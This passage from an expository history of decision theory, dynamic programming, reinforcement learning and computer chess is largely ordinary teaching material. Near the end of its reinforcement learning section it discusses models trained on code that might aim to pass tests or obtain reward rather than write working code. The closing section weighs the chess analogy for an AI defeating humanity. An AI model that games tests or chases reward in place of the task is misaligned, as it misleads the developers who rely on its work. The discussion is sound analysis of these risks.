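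The subjects then chose among actual lotteries, and three-quarters of those who had accepted independence violated it at least once. The experimenters showed them each conflict and let them change the axiom, the choices, both or neither. Across all six axioms, subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of conflicts and gave up the axiom in 13 per cent. In the 96 conflicts over independence, they changed their choices in only 34 per cent, gave up the axiom in 16 per cent and left the contradiction unresolved in 47 per cent.

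These results support Savage to some extent, since subjects who resolved a conflict over independence sided with the axiom about twice as often as against it. But in a repeat with 500 people online, subjects changed their choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and changed them just as often to fit the reversed rule, which almost nobody could defend. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute some of this to inattention. They also found that online subjects who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to give it up, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either.

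Such experiments can't establish how anyone ought to choose. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) suggests that expected utility may not be an adequate standard if people regard their violations as rational and maintain them on purpose. However, people also defend plain errors, such as the belief that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. That error is a false belief, whereas a person who accepts a lower average return for certainty need not believe anything false.

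### Risk-weighted utility and the problem of plans

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the paradoxical choices in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that rational people with the same beliefs and utilities may still differ in how much weight they give to a chance of doing better when it comes with a chance of doing worse. Expected utility theory can represent caution about money only by assuming that each extra dollar is worth less than the last. In Buchak's view, someone might value each extra dollar equally and still prefer a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

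Her formula ranks the outcomes of a gamble from worst, *x*₁, to best, *x*ₙ. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability *p*ᵢ of getting at least *x*ᵢ:

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*p*ₙ) × [*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)].

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives a 50 per cent chance of an improvement a weight of only one quarter. The economist John Quiggin proposed a similar formula in 1982 to describe how people behave, while Buchak offers hers as an account of what is rational.

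Suppose that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. An expected-utility maximiser would take both of Allais's riskier options. For an agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*², the certain million is worth 1. The riskier option in the first choice gives a 99 per cent chance of at least $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. In the second choice, the 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. This agent therefore makes the paradoxical choices, taking the certain million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second.

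The main objection is that she won't keep to her plans. Suppose someone draws a ticket in Savage's lottery and first announces only whether its number is above 11. If it is, she receives $1 million. If not, she can take $1 million or a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, she plans to take the million, because then she is certain to get $1 million whatever the number is. But if she hears that the number is 11 or lower, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to her, and the million is still worth 1. She then takes the gamble, even though her plan had allowed for this announcement.

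If she foresees this, she would pay a small fee before the draw to have the gamble withdrawn. She would also rather choose without hearing the announcement, even though it is free. An expected-utility maximiser facing the same lottery has no reason to do either. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such a person never benefits from refusing free information before a decision of this kind.

Samuelson had argued similarly in Paris that once chance has settled which part of a gamble a person faces, the part that did not happen should not affect her preference. Allais replied that reasoning from after the event ignores how the parts combine, which was what he thought mattered. Mark Machina developed a related defence in 1989. Mongin explains that independence is equivalent to a set of principles about choice over time, and that Machina rejected at least one of them. On Machina's view, a risk a person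 has already run can still matter to her next choice.

This weakens the objection, since one of its premises is close to the axiom in dispute. Someone who shares Allais's view can decide on the certain million before the draw and keep to that decision afterwards. She then pays no fee and doesn't need to avoid the announcement, but she has to turn down a gamble that she would gladly accept if it were her first offer.

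## Dynamic programming and reward-maximising agents

An expected-utility maximiser never has to hold herself to a plan in this way. If a plan is best for her before the draw, the rest of it is still best after any announcement, so she can decide again at every step and still follow the plan. Richard Bellman built dynamic programming, his method for long chains of decisions, on this property. Computer scientists later developed dynamic programming into reinforcement learning, in which an agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time.

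### Bellman at RAND

Bellman first worked at RAND in the summer of 1948 and joined full-time in 1952, giving up a tenured post at Stanford, according to the American Automatic Control Council's *Richard E. Bellman*. He recalls that in 1949 he asked Edwin Paxson what RAND was interested in, and Paxson suggested "multistage decision processes". The recollection appears in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, extracts from Bellman's autobiography that his colleague Stuart Dreyfus later published.

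Dynamic programming is a method for solving problems that involve a series of choices, each of which affects the situation the chooser faces next. In one of Bellman's early examples, a machine can dig in either of two gold mines each day. It may bring up a fixed share of the gold left in that mine, or it may break down for good. The problem came from what he called "multi-strike analysis", where the machine was presumably a bomber. The machine should dig in the mine where the gold it would bring up, multiplied by its chance of working and divided by its chance of breaking down, is larger. Bellman called a rule like this, which gives an action for every situation, a policy, and he came to regard policies as the proper solutions to such problems.

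Bellman wrote that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 to hide that he was doing mathematics from the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, who he said had "a pathological fear and hatred of the word, research". "Programming" suggested planning, and Bellman thought nobody could use "dynamic" as an insult. The dates do not fit, since Wilson took office only in January 1953 and Bellman had already used the name in the title of a 1952 paper. He may have had another official in mind, or embellished the story over the years. In the book that contains this account, he also warns that histories of discoveries mislead because their authors already know how things turned out.

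### The principle of optimality

If the fastest route from Leeds to London goes through Nottingham, its second part must be the fastest route from Nottingham to London. Otherwise the driver could save time by switching to a faster one. Bellman's principle of optimality extends this to decisions in general. Whatever the first decision and the state it leads to, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from that state onwards. When his colleague Oliver Gross complained that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman agreed and added that it was not precise either.

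The principle lets a planner work backwards from the end. A factory owner who decides every week for a year whether to repair a machine has 2<sup>52</sup> possible schedules, or about 4.5 quadrillion. But if she knows what a good machine and a worn one will be worth next week, she need only compare two options for a worn machine this week. Starting from the last week, she can plan the whole year with 52 comparisons.

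Her problem is a Markov decision process, a model of choice over time in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ R(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × V(*s*′) ]

- *s* is the present state, *a* is an action available in it, and *s*′ is a possible next state.
- V(*s*) is the value of state *s*, meaning the highest expected total of present and discounted future rewards that the agent can get from there.
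- R(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.
- P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the next state is *s*′, and Σ adds up the terms for all possible next states.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward one period away counts γ times as much as the same reward now.
- "max over *a*" means the largest result that any available action gives.

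The sum is an expected utility like the one in the umbrella example, except that the utility of each next state comes from the same equation.

### A machine that wears out

Suppose a good machine earns 10 in each period and then has a probability of 0.2 of wearing out. A worn machine can run, earning 4 and staying worn, or the owner can spend the period repairing it, which costs 5 and makes it good. With a discount factor of 0.9,

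V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(good) + 0.2 × V(worn)]

V(worn) = the larger of 4 + 0.9 × V(worn) and −5 + 0.9 × V(good).

If the owner always repairs a worn machine, V(worn) is −5 + 0.9 × V(good). Putting this into the first equation gives V(good) = 9.1 + 0.882 × V(good), so a good machine is worth about 77.1 and a worn one about 64.4. Running the worn machine for one more period before repairing it would give 4 + 0.9 × 64.4, or about 62.0, so she should repair it at once.

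Solving equations like these directly becomes laborious when there are many states and actions. Value iteration starts with a guess, usually zero for every state, and repeatedly puts the latest values into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get new ones. In this example, starting from zero, the values after n rounds are also the correct values for an owner with n periods left.

| Round | Good machine | Worn machine, if run | Worn machine, if repaired | Better choice |
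|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −5 | Run |
| 2 | 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) = 17.92 | 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 | −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4 | Run |
| 3 | 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 17.92 + 0.2 × 7.6) = 24.27 | 4 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 10.84 | −5 + 0.9 × 17.92 = 11.13 | Repair |

A repair takes three periods to pay for itself, and even then it barely does. The choice does not change after that, although the values take about 40 rounds to come within 1 of their final levels.

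The calculation depends on the owner's choice of states. If a machine that has had three repairs wears out faster than a new one, describing it only as "good" leaves out information that affects its future, and she has to add the number of repairs to the state. Bellman advised mathematicians to ask about their equations, "What state variables, and what effects did I ignore?" He thought mathematics had done little for society's larger problems because people do not understand the consequences of their decisions and, as in Hitch's criterion problem, "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise".

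### Shapley, Bellman and Howard

Lloyd Shapley, another mathematician associated with RAND, had already solved a harder problem. In *Stochastic Games* (1953), he considered a zero-sum game in which two players' moves determine both the payoff and the probability of each possible next state. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, every step of such a game carries some chance that play will stop. This has the same effect as a discount factor, because a reward that the players have a 90 per cent chance of reaching counts 0.9 times as much on average. Shapley's equation resembles Bellman's, but uses the minimax value of a game instead of a maximum. The stochastic game also has a solution in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state.

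A Markov decision process is a stochastic game with only one player, as Neyman explains in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. Shapley's result therefore covered the one-player problem four years before Bellman published his paper on "Markovian" decision processes in 1957.

Ronald Howard, who later named decision analysis, came to dynamic programming through work on mail-order catalogues. His supervisors at MIT, Philip Morse and George Kimball, had led the US Navy's wartime operations research, and Matheson (2026) credits them with helping to inspire his later work. Howard used value iteration to find a policy for mailing the catalogues of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. As Howard (2002) recalls, the model predicted that profits would rise by a few per cent, worth several million dollars a year, and the actual results were very close to the prediction. He suspected that he could find the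 best policy more directly, and spent about six months working out how. He published the method, policy iteration, in a 1960 book that uses a toymaker as its main example because the work for Sears was confidential.

Policy iteration starts with any policy, calculates its exact values and looks for improvements. If the factory owner's starting policy is never to repair, a worn machine is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 and a good one about 61.4. Repairing the worn machine would be worth −5 + 0.9 × 61.4, or about 50.3, which is more than 40, so she switches to repairing. Under the new policy, a good machine is worth 77.1 and a worn one 64.4. No further change improves the policy, so she has found the best one and its exact values in one step. Value iteration took three rounds to reach the same policy and about 40 to get close to the values, but its rounds are simpler, because each step of policy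 iteration requires solving a set of equations.

### Learning without a model

Bellman and Howard assumed that the planner knew all the rewards and probabilities. Christopher Watkins dropped this assumption in the late 1980s, while working in the AI group at Philips in England. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls asking a speaker about animal learning at a conference in 1987. Richard Sutton liked the question and gave him some papers, including one he wrote in 1983 with Andrew Barto and Charles Anderson about a program that learned to balance a pole. Watkins was sure that some theory must explain why the program worked, and he found it in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. He wondered what an animal could learn if it lived inside a Markov decision process and discovered the rewards and the next states only by acting.

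His answer was Q-learning, which he set out in his 1989 thesis. The agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing as well as possible afterwards. When it takes an action, receives a reward *r* and finds itself in state *s*′, it revises the estimate:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [ *r* + γ × (largest Q in *s*′) − old Q(*s*, *a*) ].

The step size α controls how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the agent values repairing a worn machine at 20. It repairs the machine, pays 5, and finds a good machine that it currently values at 50. Based on this experience alone, the repair is worth −5 + 0.9 × 50 = 40. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 22. The agent doesn't need to know that good machines wear out with probability 0.2, because its estimates gradually come to reflect that risk as machines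 wear out.

Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) described Q-learning as a way to solve Markov decision problems with unknown transition probabilities. Q-learning combined dynamic programming with a much older idea from psychology, that animals repeat actions that have satisfied them. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned in a related way in the 1950s. Sutton and Barto developed the field over the following decades and received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for this work in 2025.

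An agent that learns without a model has to try actions that look bad, and some of them are bad. The factory owner can compare repairing with running before she touches the machine, but a learning agent that has never tried a repair has no evidence that repairs are worthwhile. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the correct values provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Watkins now describes reinforcement learning as half an algorithm and the control of exploration as the other half.

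In Howard's method, an analyst wrote the rewards in a table and could inspect them, whereas Watkins's agent receives rewards one at a time, without access to the rule that produces them.

### The curse of dimensionality

Planning and learning from a table both fail when there are too many states. A workshop with ten machines, each good or worn, has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 states, and one with 30 machines has more than a billion. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality, because each quantity added to the description of a state multiplies the number of states. Q-learning does not need a table of probabilities, but it still needs an estimate for every action in every state.

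Backgammon has about 10<sup>20</sup> positions, and no program could visit more than a tiny fraction of them. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network to estimate a position's value from its features, so that experience with one position also changed the estimates for similar ones. His program eventually played at the level of the best human players. Most large reinforcement learning systems now rely on this kind of approximation. They can handle far more states than a table can, but they lose the guarantee that Watkins and Dayan proved for tables. Their behaviour in a new state also depends on which earlier states the network treats as similar.

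### The reward hypothesis

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Anyone who accepts both ideas should conclude that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

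*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. It represents a goal as preferences among lotteries over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, each history *h* has a utility *u*(*h*). The reward for a step can then be the utility of the history with that step minus its utility without it. This makes the hypothesis true but not very useful, since calculating the reward may require remembering the whole history.

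Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories A and B, and add the same step *t* at the beginning of both. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between the longer histories to be γ(*t*) times the strength of the preference between A and B, where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward *r* and a discount γ such that

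*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*),

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. This is the structure of the Bellman equation, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The axiom also implies that a shared first step can never reverse a preference. A tourist who wants variety breaks it, because she prefers the beach after a day at the museum and the museum after a day at the beach.

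The theorem is conditional, and Bowling and colleagues say that it neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. In response to evidence that humans are irrational, they argue that a person's goals are distinct from how she pursues them. This accounts for mistakes, but not for someone who is undecided between nursing and the cello, or who on reflection defends the usual choices in the Allais paradox. Her preferences themselves violate completeness or independence, so by the theorem no Markov reward can represent them.

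Limits on averages can violate independence too. Suppose a taxi firm wants its trips to be as fast as possible while averaging at most one speeding fine per 100 trips. Route A takes 30 minutes and brings no fines, while route B takes 20 minutes and brings two fines per 100 trips, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose it must send half its taxis by route C, which takes 40 minutes and brings no fines. Combining B with C gives an average of 30 minutes and one fine per 100 trips, which is within the limit. Combining A with C gives 35 minutes, so the firm now prefers B for the other half. It could restore independence by counting each fine as a fixed number of extra minutes, but that would be a different goal from keeping within a limit.

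### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had earlier approached the question in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice might specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions they produce. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

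In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should pick any direction and keep moving in it. Suppose some reward made both "always north" and "always east" optimal. North and east would then have to be equally good on every square, because the reward takes no account of earlier moves. Zigzagging between them would also be optimal, although it fails the task. Adding the direction of the last move to the state solves the problem, because Alice can then reward Bob for repeating it. This works in many such cases, but someone has to notice that the direction belongs in the state.

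Another example is a task that distinguishes two policies only by what they would do in a state neither ever reaches. No Markov reward can separate the two policies, but this is weaker evidence against the reward hypothesis, because Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that two policies with the same results are equally good.

Abel and colleagues also describe an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It turns Alice's requirements into inequalities and solves them as a linear program, like the diet problem. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, the experiment cannot show how often this happens with tasks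 people care about. The more important result for designers is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so Alice may need to know where Bob will act before she can choose his reward.

### Training by reward and wanting reward

By 2025, reinforcement learning was a standard stage in training language models, after they learn to predict text. The state is the text so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and the reward usually comes when the response is complete. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model trained to predict their preferences supplies the reward. For mathematics and programming, developers often base the reward on automatic checks, such as whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. They also train models on longer tasks in which the model runs programs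 or searches the web and receives the results before continuing.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. A simple scheme gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to each answer's distance from the average (0.75 for a correct answer, 0.25 for a wrong one). The reward determines how the weights change, but it need not appear in the text the model reads, and a model in ordinary use typically receives no reward.

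A program that solves the Bellman equation chooses actions for their expected reward, as does AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined as a maximiser of expected future reward. If the price of repairing the machine rises from 5 to 20, the program stops repairing as soon as someone enters the new price, because a repair is now worth less than running the worn machine. A program that learned to repair at the old price and has stopped learning will carry on repairing, because past reward gave it that habit.

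Abel and colleagues similarly distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the reward used to convey it. They also note that reward can both define the task and leave "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. A designer might give a robot extra reward for approaching a door, for instance, only because it would rarely find the door by chance. Their analysis sets aside the learning process and assumes that the agent maximises reward, so it does not address what a trained system ends up pursuing.

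Three models that have learned to write code that passes its tests could have different aims. One aims to write code that works, another aims to pass the tests, and the third aims to get the reward and passes the tests as a means to it. If all their code passes, they receive the same reward, so the training signal does not favour one over another. The third is a real possibility, especially for a model that knows how developers train such systems, but training with reinforcement learning does not guarantee it. To tell the models apart, a researcher would need evidence about how they work inside or situations in which they behave differently, such as a test with a mistake in it.

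## Minimax search and chess

The factory owner's machine wears out by chance, but a chess player faces an opponent who wants her to lose. The player can still plan backwards from the end of the game, but at the opponent's turns she has to replace Bellman's average over chance events with the reply that is worst for her. This rule, called minimax, comes from the theorem that von Neumann proved in 1928, and the first chess programs relied on it.

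### Matching pennies

Rose and Colin each put down a penny at the same moment. If the coins match, Rose wins a penny from Colin, and if they differ, he wins one from her. The table gives Rose's winnings.

| | Colin shows heads | Colin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose shows heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Rose shows tails** | −1 | 1 |

If Colin can guess which side Rose will show, he wins every time. Suppose she shows heads with probability *p*. On average she wins *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 when Colin shows heads, and 1 − 2*p* when he shows tails. If *p* is 0.6, Colin can show tails every round and win an average of 0.2 pennies. Rose breaks even against both of his choices only when *p* is one half, so her safest strategy is to toss the coin.

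The minimax theorem covers every two-person zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many choices. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities with which the players choose their moves, and E(*p*, *q*) is the first player's average winnings, then

max over *p* of [ min over *q* of E(*p*, *q*) ] = min over *q* of [ max over *p* of E(*p*, *q*) ].

The left side is the first player's guarantee and the right side is the second player's limit, as in the game between attacker and defender. In matching pennies both are zero. If the players had to pick heads or tails and stick to it, the left side would be −1 and the right side 1.

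To get this guarantee, Rose may have to give up winnings. If Colin shows heads every time out of habit, Rose could win every round by showing heads too, but if she tosses her coin she only breaks even on average.

Police have used random play of this kind. *The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis* (Elkus, 2015) describes a system in Los Angeles that used game theory to schedule random patrols against fare dodgers on public transport. People are bad at being random, so patrols they schedule themselves can fall into patterns that fare dodgers can exploit.

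### Why chess needs no coin

Rose randomises to stop Colin from predicting her choice. In chess, the players take turns and both see the whole board and every earlier move, so neither needs to randomise. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote the first published article on how to program a computer for the game, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He took from von Neumann and Morgenstern the conclusion that every chess position is either a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw with best play.

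To see why the conclusion holds, give each finished game a value of 1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. The value V of any earlier position follows from the positions one move later:

V(position) = the largest V that any legal move leads to, if it is White's turn;

V(position) = the smallest V that any legal move leads to, if it is Black's turn.

The rules force every game to end, so this procedure reaches every position, including the first. A move that leads to the best value stays best even if the opponent knows it in advance.

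Nobody knows the value of the opening position, although most experts expect a draw. Shannon proved that White can always get at least a draw in a variant where players may pass. White plays a winning first move if there is one. Otherwise White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position and has no winning move either.

Shannon joked that two players of unlimited intellect would sit down, draw for colours and look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

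### A small tree

Real players and programs look a few moves ahead and estimate who is doing better. Suppose White has two possible moves, Black has two replies to each, and the numbers are estimates of how good the resulting positions are for White.

| White's move | Black's replies lead to | Value if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or 12 | 3 |
| B | 2 or 8 | 2 |

Black will choose the smaller number each time, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. White plays A, and the minimax value of the tree is 3.

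A program can reach this answer without looking at all four positions. Once it knows that A is worth 3, it turns to B and finds the reply worth 2. B can now be worth at most 2, which is less than A, so the program skips the position worth 8. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. It never changes the answer, but the number of positions it skips depends on the order of the search. If the program had looked at the 8 first, it would have had to look at the 2 as well.

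Alpha-beta pruning helps much more in larger trees. With 30 legal moves in every position, a search that covers three moves by each side has 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, final positions. If the program always happens to try the best move first, it has to evaluate only about 54,000 of them.

### Shannon's two strategies

Searching to the end of a chess game is impractical. Shannon estimated that a position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black can go about 1,000 ways. Forty such pairs make 1,000<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>120</sup>, possible continuations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a program "calculatively rational" if it eventually finds the choice that was right when it started computing. They write that such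 a chess program may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

Shannon therefore proposed stopping the search early and scoring the positions with an evaluation function. His example compares the two sides. If K, Q, R, B, N and P are White's lead in kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns (negative if Black has more), M is White's lead in legal moves, and W is how many more pawn weaknesses White has than Black, the score is

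200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P + 0.1M − 0.5W.

If White has given up a knight for two pawns and has five more legal moves than Black, the score is −3 + 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, slightly in Black's favour. The king's value of 200 makes losing it worse than losing all the other pieces combined.

Shannon called some of these weights rough estimates, and he thought that any principle of chess probably has exceptions. The function is a stand-in for winning, much as McKean's delivery times were for profits. It can also give a badly wrong score if a program applies it at the wrong moment. Halfway through an exchange of queens, White is briefly nine points ahead, and a program that stops searching there will score the position as winning for White.

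Shannon described two ways to search. A type A program examines every continuation to a fixed depth. Searching three moves deep for each side means examining about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes a move even at a million positions a second. A type B program follows exchanges and checks until the position settles, and ignores moves that look pointless. This is closer to how people play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in one case Shannon cites, the master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

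Shannon preferred type B, but saw that choosing which moves to ignore was risky, because a move that puts a piece where the opponent can take it looks bad at first but is sometimes the strongest.

### Imitating players and learning from play

Most early chess programs built on Shannon's paper, according to the survey *Computer Chess and Search*. At IBM, Alex Bernstein wrote a type B program that considered only seven plausible moves in each position. It looked two moves ahead for each side, so it had to score 7<sup>4</sup> = 2,401 final positions, compared with about 810,000 in a full search.

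Newell, Shaw and Simon went further in the program they described in 1958. They gave it separate goals, such as keeping the material balanced, controlling the centre and bringing pieces into play. Each goal had its own routine for proposing moves, and the program analysed only the moves these routines proposed. It could then choose the first move that met a set standard, an idea from Simon's theory of choice. The program played weakly, but its builders wanted it to find good moves for the same reasons a person would. They also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

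Arthur Samuel, also at IBM, chose checkers and worked on the evaluation function. Shannon had suggested that a program might adjust its own weights after seeing which ones won games, but he thought the methods proposed so far were not very practical, and Samuel found one that worked. Suppose the program scores a position at 5, then searches several moves ahead and finds that best play leads to a position it scores at 3. The deeper score is usually more reliable, so the program changes its weights to bring the first score closer to 3. It could do this thousands of times while playing against a copy of itself.

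Samuel fixed the weight on being ahead in pieces and let the program adjust the others automatically. If the program had been free to change that weight too, it could have made its scores agree with each other without getting any better at winning.

### The fruit fly of AI

When the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for chess in 1965, he called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) argues that the fruit fly made some questions in genetics easy to study but led researchers to neglect others, such as how embryos develop. He argues that chess had a similar effect on AI by drawing researchers towards deep minimax search.

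His explanation has as much to do with the culture around chess as with its rules. Chess had prestige, a standard notation, and a large stock of recorded games. Its tournaments and numerical ratings let researchers show progress every year, which few others in AI could do. Minimax was also robust and easy to program. Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory in 1976. A programmer could change the evaluation function without changing the rest of the program, and the same program played better on a faster computer.

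Early results also favoured searching every move. In a telegraph match in 1966 and 1967, the Soviet program from Kronrod's institute played a more selective American program. The Soviet program drew the two games in which it searched three half-moves ahead and won the two in which it searched five. Ensmenger writes that researchers almost completely abandoned selective type B programs after the minimax program Chess 4.0 succeeded in American computer tournaments in the early 1970s.

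He overstates the case when he says minimax improves linearly with computer speed. The tree grows exponentially with depth, and even with ideal pruning, each further half-move takes about five or six times as much computing. But computers became that much faster every few years, and programmers could count on the gain.

John McCarthy complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. In that case, he said, "we would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." His criticism is persuasive about computer chess but less so about AI as a whole, since the builders of MYCIN and Bayesian networks were working on quite different methods in the same decades.

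### Deep Blue and after

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, is the best evidence for Ensmenger's argument. It examined about 200 million positions a second on 480 custom-built chips, and IBM dismantled it soon after the match. But it departed from a pure type A design by searching forcing lines much more deeply than others, as Shannon had recommended, and by using an evaluation function with thousands of features, many tuned with the help of grandmasters.

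Ensmenger concluded that chess had no "second act" as a tool for research. That was a reasonable judgment in 2011, when the best Go programs played at the level of a good amateur. Go has far more legal moves than chess, and no one had found a simple way to score a Go position. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It combined search with neural networks trained to evaluate positions and suggest moves. The Computer History Museum uses AlphaGo's victory to illustrate AI's turn to deep learning.

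Its successor AlphaZero brought the method back to chess. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess engines, it won 155 games and lost 6, according to results published in 2018. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. It used Shannon's type B strategy, but learned which moves to examine. The same algorithm also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. Chess did eventually contribute to more general methods, but only after researchers brought in ideas developed elsewhere.

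In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network to play chess without search. They used ten million games, labelled with Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each legal move. The network estimates these chances for the current position and plays the move with the highest chance, without examining possible replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster strength.

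Shannon considered a "dictionary" that would list the right move for every position, but dismissed it because there are about 10<sup>43</sup> positions. The network is something like a compressed and imperfect version of that dictionary. It shows that strong play does not prove that a player is searching explicitly during the game. But the network learned from estimates that Stockfish had produced by searching, so its play still depended on search done before training. The network had trouble finishing some games it was winning easily. When many moves preserve a win, a player who chooses each move independently can keep making winning moves without getting closer to mate.

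### What a game of chess takes for granted

Shannon chose chess partly because it is "sharply defined", with a known set of moves and checkmate as the goal. He hoped that it would lead to work on harder problems, including strategic decisions in "simplified military operations". Someone would first have to simplify those operations. Elkus points out that games are contrived environments whose players have already learned the rules and conventions.

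When a company negotiates with a supplier, either side can propose a term that the other has never thought of, so nobody can list all the possible moves. A court or a new law may change the rules halfway through. The company's managers may disagree about whether a low price or a reliable partner counts as winning, which is Hitch's criterion problem again. Both sides lose if the deal falls through, so the supplier is not a pure opponent.

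Minimax leads to bad choices in such a case. In the small tree, suppose White's best outcome after B is worth 20 instead of 8. Minimax still chooses A, because Black would never allow the 20. But if the other player is a supplier who also gains most from the outcome worth 20, B is the better choice.

### The stronger player

Writers on AI risk use chess to explain how someone could expect to lose to a machine without knowing how it would win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest of these writers, made the argument in 2008 using Kasparov as the example. An amateur who plays Kasparov cannot predict his moves, because if she could, she would play as well as he does. She can still predict with great confidence that he will win. By analogy, nobody could be expected to say exactly how a much more intelligent AI would defeat humanity, and people's inability to think of a way is little comfort.

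Shannon had noticed something similar. The designer of a chess program could in principle calculate each of its moves, and so play as well as it does. In practice the calculation would take too long, and given equal time the machine might well beat its designer.

The argument is right that one can predict the result without predicting the moves. But confidence in that prediction needs a basis, which in chess is a long record of games played under the same rules. Under the Elo system, which turns results into ratings, a player rated 400 points above another should score about 91 per cent against her. There is no comparable record of contests between humanity and a more intelligent machine, and skill at one game need not carry over to another. Elkus points out that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov but could not play poker.

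Skill also matters less in some contests than in others. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw with a careful child. Even the best chess engine will lose if it starts with only a king against an opponent who has a king and queen and knows the standard checkmate. So the argument depends on what resources an AI would start with and how much its intelligence could add to them, whereas the chess analogy assumes that the two sides start with roughly equal resources.

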